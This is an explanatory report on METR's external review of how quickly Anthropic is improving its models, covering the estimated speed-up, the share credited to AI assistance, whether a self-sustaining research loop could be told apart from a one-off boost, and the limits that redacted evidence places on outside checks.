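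The best outside evidence so far on how fast Anthropic is improving its models comes from METR, which reviewed internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

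METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI still contributed mainly by assisting people. In informal polls in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. It also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that its measure covers tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI may have improved more than on other tasks.

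A doubling in speed does not show that the loop can sustain itself. If coding agents doubled research effort once and then stopped improving, the growth rate in the model would double immediately and then gradually fall back as ideas became harder to find. A self-sustaining loop could look the same for the first year. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how much each new AI model adds to the work on the next one. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this.

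Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.
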